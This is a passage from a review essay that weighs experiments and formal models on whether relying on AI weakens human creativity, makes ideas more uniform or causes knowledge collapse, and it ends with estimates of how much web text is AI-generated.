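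In this final round, people who had seen strategies came up with significantly less original ideas than people who had received no help. Their ideas were also more similar to one another, both within each person's list and across the group. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group in originality or variety.

One reason may be that they hadn't relied much on the AI, which in the equation means they handed over only a small share of the work. The AI's ideas scored about half a point higher for originality than people's own ideas on a five-point scale, yet people's scores did not rise when they had access to the AI's ideas.

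The second experiment tested convergent thinking, the ability to find a single right answer. The 640 participants looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". For three puzzles, one group saw GPT-4o's answer, another saw words GPT-4o associated with each clue, and the rest worked alone. Everyone then tried two more puzzles alone. The group that had seen associated words scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group that had seen answers did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

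The interval may be too narrow because the analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as independent. If someone who solves one puzzle is more likely to solve the other, the second answer adds less information than an independent answer would.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that AI help may hinder people when they later work alone, but the significant losses occurred only in the groups that received guidance. Those losses are unlikely to be atrophy, since people had used AI for no more than six minutes. The participants may have been tired from reading the extra material, or still trying to apply a strategy that didn't suit the new object. The lack of significant losses from ready-made ideas and answers doesn't prove that these are harmless, because the first experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting even a moderate effect.

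A set of larger trials found that AI help can make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. In the first trial, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Former AI users solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

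The second trial, with 667 people, excluded some participants based on a pretest and gave the control group a similar sidebar. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), or from 0.42 to 0.19 standard deviations. Differences in ability or setup may therefore have inflated the first result, although some of the effect remained.

Health Nerd (2026), in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?*, answers "Probably not" and sees little reason to worry about occasional use. The control group had just practised on 12 problems without help, so it may have improved while the AI group missed the practice. In the equation, the AI group would then have a smaller gain from p × (1 − a), with no increase in d. Fraction problems are also a poor proxy for creative work, though persistence probably matters in both, since a novelist who gives up easily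 won't finish a book.

### A week of ChatGPT and a test a month later

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 61 university students to work with ChatGPT or alone. Each day for a week, the students listed uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. Nobody used ChatGPT on the first or last day of that week. On day 30, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

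While students had ChatGPT, their ideas scored much higher. On day 6, their average novelty score was 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the control group. On day 7, without ChatGPT, they did no worse than the control group, scoring 17.6 to its 13.0. Comparing the groups on the same day is fairer than looking at the ChatGPT group's drop from day 6 to day 7, because scores also varied widely from day to day among students who never used ChatGPT, from 7.5 on the first day to 30.8 on the second, possibly because some objects suggest more unusual uses than others.

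The ChatGPT group may even have done slightly better than the control group. One table in the paper shows them scoring significantly higher for novelty on day 30, although the text reports no difference. The novelty score adds up the ratings of all of a student's ideas, so a student could score higher by listing more ideas as well as by having more original ones. The ChatGPT group also had slightly higher scores on day 1, and with so many comparisons, one significant difference could easily be due to chance.

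The experiment is also relevant to Gupta and Shabista's worry about judgement. Each student picked the idea they considered their most creative. On day 7, the novelty rating of that idea was below the student's highest by an average of 1.03 points among former ChatGPT users and 0.97 points in the control group. So five days of using ChatGPT did not make students noticeably worse at recognising their own good ideas.

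These results are evidence against a large, rapid loss of ability, but the experiments could have missed a smaller one. An experiment with about 30 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.7 standard deviations. The losses in the fraction trials were much smaller than that.

Similarity followed a different pattern. In the task of listing uses, the ChatGPT group's answers had an average embedding similarity about 0.13 higher than the control group's while they had ChatGPT. The gap was 0.03 on day 7 (0.36 against 0.33) and 0.06 on day 30 (0.39 against 0.33). Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the homogenisation persisted.

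This is plausible but not certain. An effect of past ChatGPT use should fade with time, yet the gap was larger after a month than after a day. Students may have kept using ChatGPT on their own, or the sponge may have brought out differences that the earlier object didn't. Another measure, the area the answers covered on a map of their embeddings, was the same for both groups on day 7 (0.22) but smaller for former ChatGPT users on day 30 (0.15 versus 0.23). Since each answer is compared with many others, one or two unusual students can also shift a group's average.

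If the effect is real, people can recover their ability to have good ideas, but their ideas can remain more alike. For example, students who had seen ChatGPT turn bottles, tyres and shoes into plant pots might think of a plant pot when they saw a sponge. This would be an example of the human learning loop. Adding people to an AI loop would also be a less effective remedy, because some of the ideas they contributed would be ones they had absorbed from AI.

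The results so far differ for quality and similarity. All comparisons in this table are with people who had no AI help during the experiment.

| AI help before the unaided test | Quality afterwards | Similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for three objects (Kumar and colleagues) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Strategies for three objects (Kumar and colleagues) | Lower | Higher |
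| Answers to three word puzzles (Kumar and colleagues) | No significant difference | Not applicable |
| Associated words for three puzzles (Kumar and colleagues) | Lower | Not applicable |
| ChatGPT for five days, tested the next day (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | Similar or slightly higher | Slightly higher on one measure, the same on another |
| ChatGPT for five days, tested on day 30 (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | Similar or slightly higher | Higher |

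### The "creativity scar"

The laboratory results of the week-long experiment show neither a fall in creativity below the control group nor permanent damage, but the study has become known for much more alarming claims. Ghauri (2026), in *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop*, writes that creativity fell below its original level once people lost access to AI, and that the researchers call this a "creativity scar". Baskan, in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, notes that the study went viral because of a claim that recent ChatGPT users may have suffered permanent harm.

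Ghauri also describes an analysis of 419,000 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Researchers who used AI published more papers, and in higher-ranked journals. The analysis covers far more people than the laboratory experiment, but it does not show what happens when they stop using AI. The students who lost access to ChatGPT were a separate group of 61.

The journal data are also hard to interpret as a measure of creativity. A highly ranked journal may publish a careful but unoriginal paper, and AI could improve a paper's English without affecting its ideas. Productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AI. The two parts of the study are therefore consistent with a temporary benefit from AI, but the large number of papers does not strengthen the evidence for a scar.

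Brain recordings have caused similar alarm. *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (Chayka, 2025) describes an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which students wrote essays unaided, with Google Search or with ChatGPT while a headset recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the least activity, as one would expect while a tool did part of their work.

To find out whether ability had declined, the researchers would need to compare people's performance after taking ChatGPT away. Some ChatGPT users did write without it in a later session, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part, including people who switched in the other direction. This is too few to show much about lasting effects. Weaker activity in a brain recording is also not the same as a less creative essay.

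### Beginners and trained creators

Aru's distinction between adults and children suggests that AI could affect beginners and trained creators differently. The skill equation shows why the difference could be hard to see. Suppose again that d and p are 0.1, and that a trained illustrator and a complete beginner each hand half of their work to AI.

| | Skill at the start | After 10 periods without AI | After 10 periods with AI |
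|---|---|---|---|
| Trained illustrator | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Beginner | 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The illustrator and the beginner each end up about 0.33 lower with AI than without it, but the illustrator gets worse while the beginner improves. A teacher who looked only at the beginner's progress might conclude that AI was doing no harm. To notice the loss, the teacher would need to compare the beginner with someone who had learned without AI.

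The illustrator may also lose skill more slowly than this. If d and p were both 0.01, her skill would still be at 0.95 after ten periods. Gupta and Shabista expect beginners to be more vulnerable because they have not yet built solid skills, but they warn that experts could decline too if they stop practising.

Direct evidence on this is scarce. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) reports that studies of AI and thinking have almost exclusively involved adults and university students. Researchers have therefore rarely studied the people Aru and León-Domínguez worry about most. The creative experiments above recruited university students and people from an online panel, and did not compare professionals with beginners.

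The closest long-term evidence on beginners comes from school subjects. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a study in which the effect was small in the first month, grew to a 22% loss in mathematics after six months, and then held steady. The researchers also checked exams that were identical across a county, in case teachers had made their own exams easier as pupils did worse.

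The equation predicts that the loss will level off if people keep handing over the same share of their work. If 90% of the eventual loss had appeared after six months, d would be about 0.32 a month, since 0.68⁶ is about 0.1, and roughly a third of the eventual loss should have appeared in the first month. The study found only a small effect by then, perhaps because pupils were still working out how to use AI for their homework and handed over more of it later.

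By contrast, PPC Land notes that a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 Turkish pupils found a negative effect within one 90-minute session. Those pupils had an AI system already loaded with the homework questions, so they could hand the work to it immediately.

The 22% figure should not be applied to creativity. A pupil who lets AI do the algebra homework doesn't learn what the exam tests, whereas a young writer may learn something from reading a good AI story. But the study shows that a loss can take months to build up, so a week-long experiment on creative work would miss such a loss.

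The people who could lose most from using AI may also be the most tempted to use it. If AI helps weaker writers most, as it did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, beginners benefit immediately from handing over work, while the harm appears only later, when they write alone.

### Answers or coaching?

The equation suggests that an AI coach should be safer than an AI that gives answers, because people who do their own work still get practice. Kumar and colleagues expected coaching to have more lasting benefits, but found that the coached groups did worst when they later worked alone.

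This is weak evidence against coaching in general. Their "coach" showed people a fixed list of strategies or word associations and could not respond to what they did with it. A human writing teacher might read a draft, ask why a character leaves home, and wait for the student's answer. The guidance also gave people more to read than a direct answer did, and they had at most two minutes for each task. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra mental effort could still help over a longer period, as it has in education experiments.

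The result does show that guidance can make people's ideas more alike even when it doesn't supply any ideas. If thousands of people learn to ask what they could combine each object with, their ideas may converge even though each person did the thinking. So a coach that protects individual skill might still reduce collective diversity, especially if it teaches everyone the same method.

Žnidarič and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, which found that ChatGPT generally helped students learn, but that the benefits tended to decline when students used it for long periods or in place of their own thinking. This supports the idea that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it, although learning a subject is not the same as becoming more creative.

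Gupta and Shabista suggest that people should come up with their own ideas before consulting AI. They borrow the idea from mathematics lessons in which pupils estimate an answer before using a calculator. A writer who drafts three plots before asking a chatbot for more would still get much of the practice of inventing plots, and could compare the chatbot's suggestions with her own. She might still drop her own plots in favour of the chatbot's, so the habit could preserve her skill without making her published stories more varied. Gupta and Shabista list testing such remedies as future work.

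## When do models of a whole society predict stagnation?

Formal models of a whole society predict stagnation when people rely heavily on AI and nothing replaces the knowledge or variety that their own efforts used to supply. In several of these models, a small inflow of new knowledge or variety that doesn't depend on people's incentives prevents total collapse, although much may still be lost. Nobody has measured most of the quantities that decide the outcome.

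The loops and retraining experiments described above mostly leave out people's choices, such as turning to AI because it is cheap or going back to books because AI has become dull. The models below differ mainly in whether these choices correct the loss or deepen it.

### Cheap answers from the middle of the range

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, describes knowledge collapse as a narrowing of both the ideas in circulation and what people think is worth looking for. His model represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-like curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something and how. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, which is like doing research in an archive, or pay less for an AI answer, which always lies within 0.75 standard deviations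 of the middle. On an ordinary bell curve, that cut-off excludes 45% of what there is to know.

The public forms its picture of the subject from the latest 100 draws, whatever their source. The calculation puts a small bump at each draw and adds up the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation. If most draws come from AI, the bumps pile up in the middle. Peterson measures the public's error by the Hellinger distance between its curve, p, and the true curve, q:

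H = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

H is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

People earn more if their draw moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them. But people can judge each source only by its returns in earlier rounds, and by default they adjust their estimates slowly. More than half of the full-price draws also fall in the middle of the distribution, where they may add little. A modest discount can therefore make AI seem the better choice.

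Without a discount on AI, the public's picture was 0.09 from the truth after nine generations. When AI was 20% cheaper, the distance was 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times as far from the truth. A 50% discount raised the distance to 0.40. Peterson reports this as 3.2 times as far, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The losses build up only if each new generation takes the public's current view of a subject to be its full range. In the model, this happens every ten rounds, and both sources narrow to match. If everyone used only AI, the spread of ideas would fall to 42% of its original level in one generation. If the next generation treated that narrower range as a complete bell curve and cut off its tails too, the spread would fall to 17%. When Peterson removed generational change, the public still lost rare ideas, but the loss did not grow over time.

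This assumption is hard to defend for human generations, because libraries keep books that nobody has read for decades. It fits Peterson's other interpretation better, in which each "generation" is another layer of AI, such as a summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited pages.

The fixed cut-off is also doubtful, because people can ask for unusual answers. Peterson asked four language models what human well-being depends on, according to philosophers, and scored how evenly the answers covered 2,693 thinkers and traditions, with 1 meaning that each came up equally often. Answers to a plain question scored 0.55 on average, while answers to questions about named regions, such as China or the Islamic world, scored 0.86. In the simulation, the damage was minimal when the cut-off was moved to two standard deviations.

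### Accepting the default to save effort

Variety can fall even if AI is able to match any taste, because explaining an unusual taste takes work. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who already know how to do a task and want the result to suit them. Each user sends the AI a message about her taste, for example by writing a detailed prompt or editing a draft. The AI treats the message as a noisy measurement and returns:

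output = k × message + (1 − k) × average taste, where k = V / (V + n)

V is the variance of people's tastes, as the AI learned it in training, and n is the variance of the noise in the message. A more detailed message has less noise, which brings k closer to 1. The user weighs the expected squared difference between the output and her taste against the effort of explaining herself, which is −(λ/2) ln(1 − k) before any retraining. A perfect match would need k = 1, which would take infinite effort.

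The table shows the best choices when V and λ are both 1, the values Castro and colleagues use in their main illustration.

| Distance of a user's taste from the average | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of her output from the average taste | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 2.56 |
| Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Users whose taste is within 0.87 standard deviations of the average, about 61% of them, accept the default without explaining what they want. Those just inside this limit lose the most of their own voice. People with very unusual tastes would find the default so unsuitable that they would make the effort to explain.

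If the developer retrains the AI on these outputs, V falls and the same message has less influence. For example, with n at 0.25, k is 0.8 when V is 1 but only 0.29 when V is 0.1. Users then have to explain more to get the same result, and some give up, which makes the next AI even narrower.

Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses AI and no taste lies beyond some fixed distance from the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If tastes have no such limit, someone always finds it worthwhile to explain their taste to the AI, so outputs never become completely identical. Their variance may still shrink towards zero. The researchers expect this when tastes follow a bell curve but have not proved it.

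The result changes if people can work without AI at a fixed cost. Suppose this cost is 2 and the AI has narrowed so far that it gives everyone the average. Anyone more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations from the average would rather work alone, which is about 16% of people. Their work then widens the AI's training data, the AI becomes useful to them again, and they return to it. In the simulations, variety falls and recovers in cycles, and Castro and colleagues prove that the variance never falls below some positive level.

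Creative atrophy would make it harder to work alone and so weaken this escape from stagnation, especially if it affected the people with the most unusual tastes.

These people are also the most valuable source of training data. In simulations where everyone used AI, adding human work from the most unusual 1% of the population kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 1 for people's tastes. Adding work from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05, because the AI already produced similar work. A developer that simply bought more human text could therefore gain very little variety. Making AI easier to steer also helps, if it happens before variety has disappeared.

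Total collapse depends on each new AI learning only from the latest outputs, as in the retraining experiments that replaced old data. An AI that also learned from the original human work would retain more information about unusual tastes. The model also doesn't include a stock of ideas that could stop growing, so it concerns homogenisation more than stagnation.

### When learning no longer pays

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a stock of general knowledge that people must keep renewing. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work in general and what is wrong with a particular patient. Studying a difficult case teaches her about both, but her reward comes from treating the patient. Her small contribution to medicine mostly benefits other doctors, so it doesn't affect how hard she works. If AI tells her what is wrong with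 the patient, she has less reason to study the case, and medicine loses that contribution.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error. With precision x, the chance that an estimate is close enough to the truth is:

G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of success, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. People choose the level of effort, e, at which a little more would bring exactly as much benefit as it costs:

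Δ G(X) λ g(s + λe + A) = e^(α − 1)

The right side is the burden of a little more effort, and α determines how fast this burden rises. On the left, X is the precision of general knowledge, and Δ is the extra payoff from getting both the general and the specific part right. The sum s + λe + A is the precision of what a person knows about her own case, which combines what she already knew (s), what her effort adds (λe) and what the AI adds (A). g is the slope of G, so it measures how much a little more precision improves her chances.

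More general knowledge raises G(X) and makes effort more worthwhile. More accurate AI makes effort less worthwhile, because a doctor who is already right about the patient 95% of the time has little to gain from further study. Raising precision from 1 to 4 cuts g by 89%, from 0.242 to 0.027.

Effort also determines how much general knowledge the next generation inherits:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + γNeₜ) + v

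N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and γ is how much a unit of effort reveals about the general part. The last term, v, is how much the world changes between periods, for example through new diseases. Suppose v is 0.05, X is 4 and people's effort adds 1 to the stock. The stock stays at 4, because 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 1/4. If people stop learning, it falls to 3.3, then to 2.9, and keeps falling towards zero.

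Zero is always a possible end state, because specific knowledge is useless in this model without general knowledge, so nobody makes an effort. Whether a society that comes close to zero can recover depends on how fast effort falls as knowledge does. Setting Xₜ₊₁ equal to Xₜ shows that effort must add about vX² to keep a small stock steady. For small X, G(X) is roughly proportional to √X. The effort condition then makes e^(α − 1) proportional to √X, which means:

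e is proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1)))

If effort shrinks faster than X², the collapsed state is locally stable, so a society near it gets pulled in. This requires 1/(2(α − 1)) > 2, or equivalently α − 1 < 1/4.

For example, if a small stock of knowledge falls to a hundredth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth. With α at 1.5, people's actual effort falls only to a hundredth, so knowledge eventually recovers. With α at 1.2, their effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

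This condition requires a 1% fall in the reward for effort to reduce effort by more than 4%. In the common textbook case of α = 2, it reduces effort by only 1%. If AI supplied most of the precision, the 89% fall in reward described above would cut effort by about 89% when α is 2, but by more than 99.99% when α is 1.2. People who learn out of curiosity, for exams or from professional pride are unlikely to respond that strongly.

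If effort is this sensitive, a society with moderately accurate AI has a tipping point in its stock of general knowledge. The stock settles at a high level if it starts above that point and falls to zero if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy every society ends up with no general knowledge. Near that threshold, a small improvement in AI could eventually cause a sudden and complete loss.

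When effort is less sensitive, the stock always settles above zero, but it settles at a lower level as AI becomes more accurate. It approaches zero only as accuracy increases without limit. The 1/4 condition therefore separates a sudden collapse from a gradual decline.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of the model often leave out the condition on effort. It also describes AI becoming less reliable as general knowledge decays. The main equations don't include this, because they keep A constant even when no general knowledge is left. If A fell too, people would have more reason to study, and a collapse would be less likely.

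An older result about copying, Rogers' paradox, shows how such a correction can work. Copying takes less effort than learning first-hand, so it spreads until too few people are learning first-hand to keep the copied knowledge up to date. Copying then loses its advantage, and society does no better than it did without copying. But some people keep learning first-hand because they still benefit from it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects this paradox to model collapse by adding a second kind of copying, in which AI models learn from text that other models wrote.

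### Synthetic data, accuracy limits and grandmothers

The main version of the model assumes that AI never discovers anything of general use. This is already wrong for mathematics, where computers can check proofs and AI produces new results. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore add an extension in which synthetic data contributes a fixed amount of precision, S, in every period:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + γNeₜ + S) + v

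The stock of knowledge can no longer stay at zero, because it grows again even if nobody makes an effort. More accurate advice still discourages effort and lowers the stock, so the society may settle at a low level of knowledge.

A short calculation shows how low. If a total of E enters the stock each period from any source, the stock settles where X² + EX = E/v. With v at 0.05, this gives:

| Added each period (E) | Long-run stock (X) | Chance of getting the general part right |
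|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the inflow of new knowledge falls to a tenth of its original amount, about a third of the stock remains. Even a small inflow therefore makes a large difference compared with none, though it doesn't maintain the original stock.

That supply could also come from people. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical people who each live for one period, so nobody is experienced or has the job of looking after knowledge. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who argue that women past childbearing age shaped human evolution by helping to provide for younger relatives. Teachers, editors and senior doctors play a similar role for knowledge. They do not work for the reward that AI takes away, so their effort would continue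 and the stock would never reach zero.

The objection is mathematically sound, since these experts have the same effect as S. But the table suggests that a few of them could maintain only part of the stock. They will also need to be replaced, and if beginners hand their cases to AI, fewer may become the experienced doctors who would maintain medical knowledge thirty years later. Robbins's experts might therefore only delay a decline by a generation unless institutions keep training replacements.

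Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggest limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise. If society's knowledge has already fallen too far, a regulator would first suppress the advice completely until knowledge recovers, and then allow accuracy up to the level that is best in the long run. That level is limited because more accurate advice helps people now but reduces the knowledge that later generations inherit.

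This policy would be risky to carry out. When very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy approaches 1/α times the threshold that causes a collapse. When there is a tipping point, α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the threshold. A regulator that overestimated the threshold by 25% could cause the collapse it meant to prevent. The calculation also uses only long-run averages, so it leaves out the harm to patients who receive worse treatment while the advice is suppressed.

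Better sharing of human knowledge carries no such risk in the model. A larger N always raises both the stock of knowledge and people's welfare, because each discovery reaches more people. AI could help by collecting what people learn. But Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that knowledge still vanishes as AI advice becomes extremely accurate, unless AI improves sharing fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

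Fetzer argues in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that some knowledge collapse has already happened without AI, in Britain's skilled trades. He suggests that employers had less reason to train people who could easily leave. He offers no data, but his argument illustrates how skill in an occupation could fall for reasons other than AI.

### How a narrower spread of skill can slow progress

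Skills can also fade because most learners end up worse than the person they copy. Henrich's 2004 model of cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last, explains how skills can grow anyway. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to AI.

In each generation, N people copy the most skilled person of the previous one, whose skill is z. A typical learner falls short by a, but results vary, and b measures their spread. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve often used for the best of several attempts. The chance that one learner's skill is no higher than x is exp(−e^(−(x − z + a)/b)). The chance that this is true of all N learners is therefore:

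exp(−N e^(−(x − z + a)/b)) = exp(−e^(−(x − z + a − b ln N)/b))

This is the same curve moved up by b ln N. The mean of a Gumbel curve lies 0.577b above its peak, so the best learner reaches an average of z − a + b(0.577 + ln N). Skill grows from one generation to the next only if:

b(0.577 + ln N) > a

With a at 5 and b at 1, a population needs about 83 learners for skill to grow. If b falls to 0.8, it needs about 291, because when learners' results are more alike, it takes many more of them to produce one who surpasses the previous generation's best.

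Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the copying loss and the spread. In their main comparison, the loss falls by 20% and the spread by 5% for people who ask AI for advice but do the work themselves. Both fall by 50% for people who let AI do most of the work. The table applies these reductions to 1,000 learners, with a = 5 and b = 1 before AI.

| | No AI | AI gives advice | AI does most of the work |
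|---|---|---|---|
| Copying loss (a) | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Spread (b) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Average learner, compared with the previous best | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Best learner, compared with the previous best | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.2 |

A person does best individually by handing most of the work to AI, since this brings her closest to the person she copies. But if everyone does this, the best learner improves only half as much per generation as she would without AI. In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the population that handed over most of the work was ahead at first, but the population that used AI for advice overtook it after 18 generations.

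Even the heavy use of AI in this example only slows progress, and using AI for advice speeds it up. With heavy use, the minimum population is still 83 because the copying loss and the spread in skill fell by the same proportion. For growth to stop among 1,000 learners, an AI that cut the copying loss by 20% would have to cut the spread by 47%. The prediction of stagnation therefore depends on AI reducing the spread in skill much more than it reduces the copying loss.

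In Zhong and colleagues' model, handing the work to AI became the dominant strategy when everyone could copy AI habits from everyone else. Using AI for advice could win if people belonged to separate groups, because groups that kept more variation eventually became more skilled and others copied their habits. In tests over many runs, this required people to copy habits from their own group more than about 90% of the time, and few artists or programmers learn from a group that isolated.

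Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model lacks strong quantitative validation and that AI might speed up each round of learning. If people learned from one another twice as often, halving the improvement per round would leave their yearly improvement unchanged. The model also assumes that AI is never the best performer and that all skill can be measured on a single scale. A single scale suits a craft with a clear standard, such as building a fast canoe, better than it suits fiction, where a new style may be neither better nor worse than an old one.

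### One AI or many?

Zhong and colleagues recommend training several specialised models, which could preserve differences between groups. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying whose information shapes everyone's beliefs.

In their model, each person starts with one piece of information about an unknown number, then repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of people she listens to. The best possible answer is the simple average of the starting information. Everyone eventually agrees on an answer, but well-connected people have too much influence on it. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority's information then gets 78% of the influence, although its fair share is 67%.

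An AI system can correct or worsen this. It learns a weighted average of people's current beliefs, mₜ, and gives its answer, aₜ, back to them:

aₜ₊₁ = ρaₜ + (1 − ρ)mₜ

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. It then learns from beliefs that already give the majority too much influence, including some it helped to form, and passes the distortion on. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that below a certain ρ, essentially no choice of training weights improves on a society without AI across the whole range of conditions they consider, whereas some choices do if the AI updates slowly enough.

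Giving the minority more weight doesn't always solve the problem. If people rely only lightly on AI, it helps when the groups are moderately separate, but it overcorrects when they mix freely and can also do harm when they hardly communicate. In the example above, if both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the final belief less accurate.

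In this model, local AI systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, always improve learning. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the local systems' advantage comes partly from the model's assumptions, because each local system learns only from the informed group, while the global one must use the same training weights for every topic. A global AI that could recognise which people know about each topic might avoid the problem.

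The model doesn't show that AI makes beliefs more alike, because everyone ends up agreeing even without it. It also adds no new information after the start, so knowledge cannot grow with or without AI. Its result is about whether a society uses what it already knows, not whether it keeps having new ideas.

### What each model needs, and what researchers have measured

| Model | What gets worse | What this requires | What can prevent it |
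|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson | The public's range of ideas | AI omits rare ideas, and new generations forget them | People quickly notice that rare ideas are valuable |
| Castro and colleagues | The variety of works | Everyone uses AI that learns only from the latest outputs | Some people work alone |
| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | The stock of general knowledge | Effort responds very strongly to rewards, or AI is extremely accurate | New knowledge arrives that doesn't depend on those rewards |
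| Zhong and colleagues | The growth of skill | AI reduces the spread of skill much more than copying mistakes | People use AI mainly for advice |
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | The accuracy of shared beliefs | One AI learns quickly from everyone's current beliefs | AI updates slowly or learns from local experts |

Only two of these models contain something that accumulates. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, the amount that can accumulate is limited even without AI, because the world keeps changing. Only Zhong and colleagues' model describes open-ended growth, and in that model AI may speed it up. None of the models' main versions lets AI combine old ideas into new ones, which is central to Ghafouri's theory of recombination.

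Of Peterson's assumptions, the cut-off has the closest match in existing data. It leaves AI with about 55% of the range of ideas, while Yang, Wenger and So found that single models covered 35% to 47% of human answers in the tasks they tested. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that the cut-off is not far too strict for people who all send the same plain request. Peterson chose the discount and how fast people learn for the simulation, rather than estimating them from data.

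Castro and colleagues do not estimate how many people accept AI's default output or how many would rather work alone than accept it, though these would be the most useful figures for their model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that a threshold for updating speed exists, but they do not calculate it for any real AI system.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's most alarming result depends on how strongly effort responds to rewards (α), but they do not estimate it. They cite falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. These declines are consistent with AI replacing some public contributions, but estimating α would also require showing how much the reward for learning had fallen.

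Similarity scores don't measure the spread of skill in Henrich's model, because two stories can have similar plots and still differ greatly in quality. Doshi and Hauser offer a better clue. They found that AI ideas helped the least creative writers most and the most creative hardly at all, which fits the assumption that AI reduces both mistakes and the spread of skill. But their study covered a single round of writing, so it doesn't show how much either would fall over a generation.

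## Have culture, language and science become more uniform since 2022?

Writing style has become somewhat more uniform since 2022 in several areas where researchers have measured it. There is less evidence on ideas, it is more mixed, and very little of it isolates the effect of recycling. Many of the changes could come from large numbers of people each using AI once, and some began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

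Chatbots use the word "delve" far more than people do. If it appears on more web pages because chatbots wrote them, that is simple adoption. If people who never use a chatbot start saying it because they keep reading it, or a new model learns it from an older model's pages, that is recycling. If the word was already spreading in 2019, part of the rise is an older trend.

### How much new material comes from AI?

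Large-scale recycling requires a large supply of AI outputs. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web that is used to train language models. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

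Other estimates range from 10% to about half, mainly because they count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the Pew Research Center, covers only English-language pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers newly published websites saved by the Internet Archive. *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* describes the company Graphite's study of 65,000 web addresses, which covered only articles and lists.

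| Study | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
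| Graphite | New articles | Up to May 2025 | About half |

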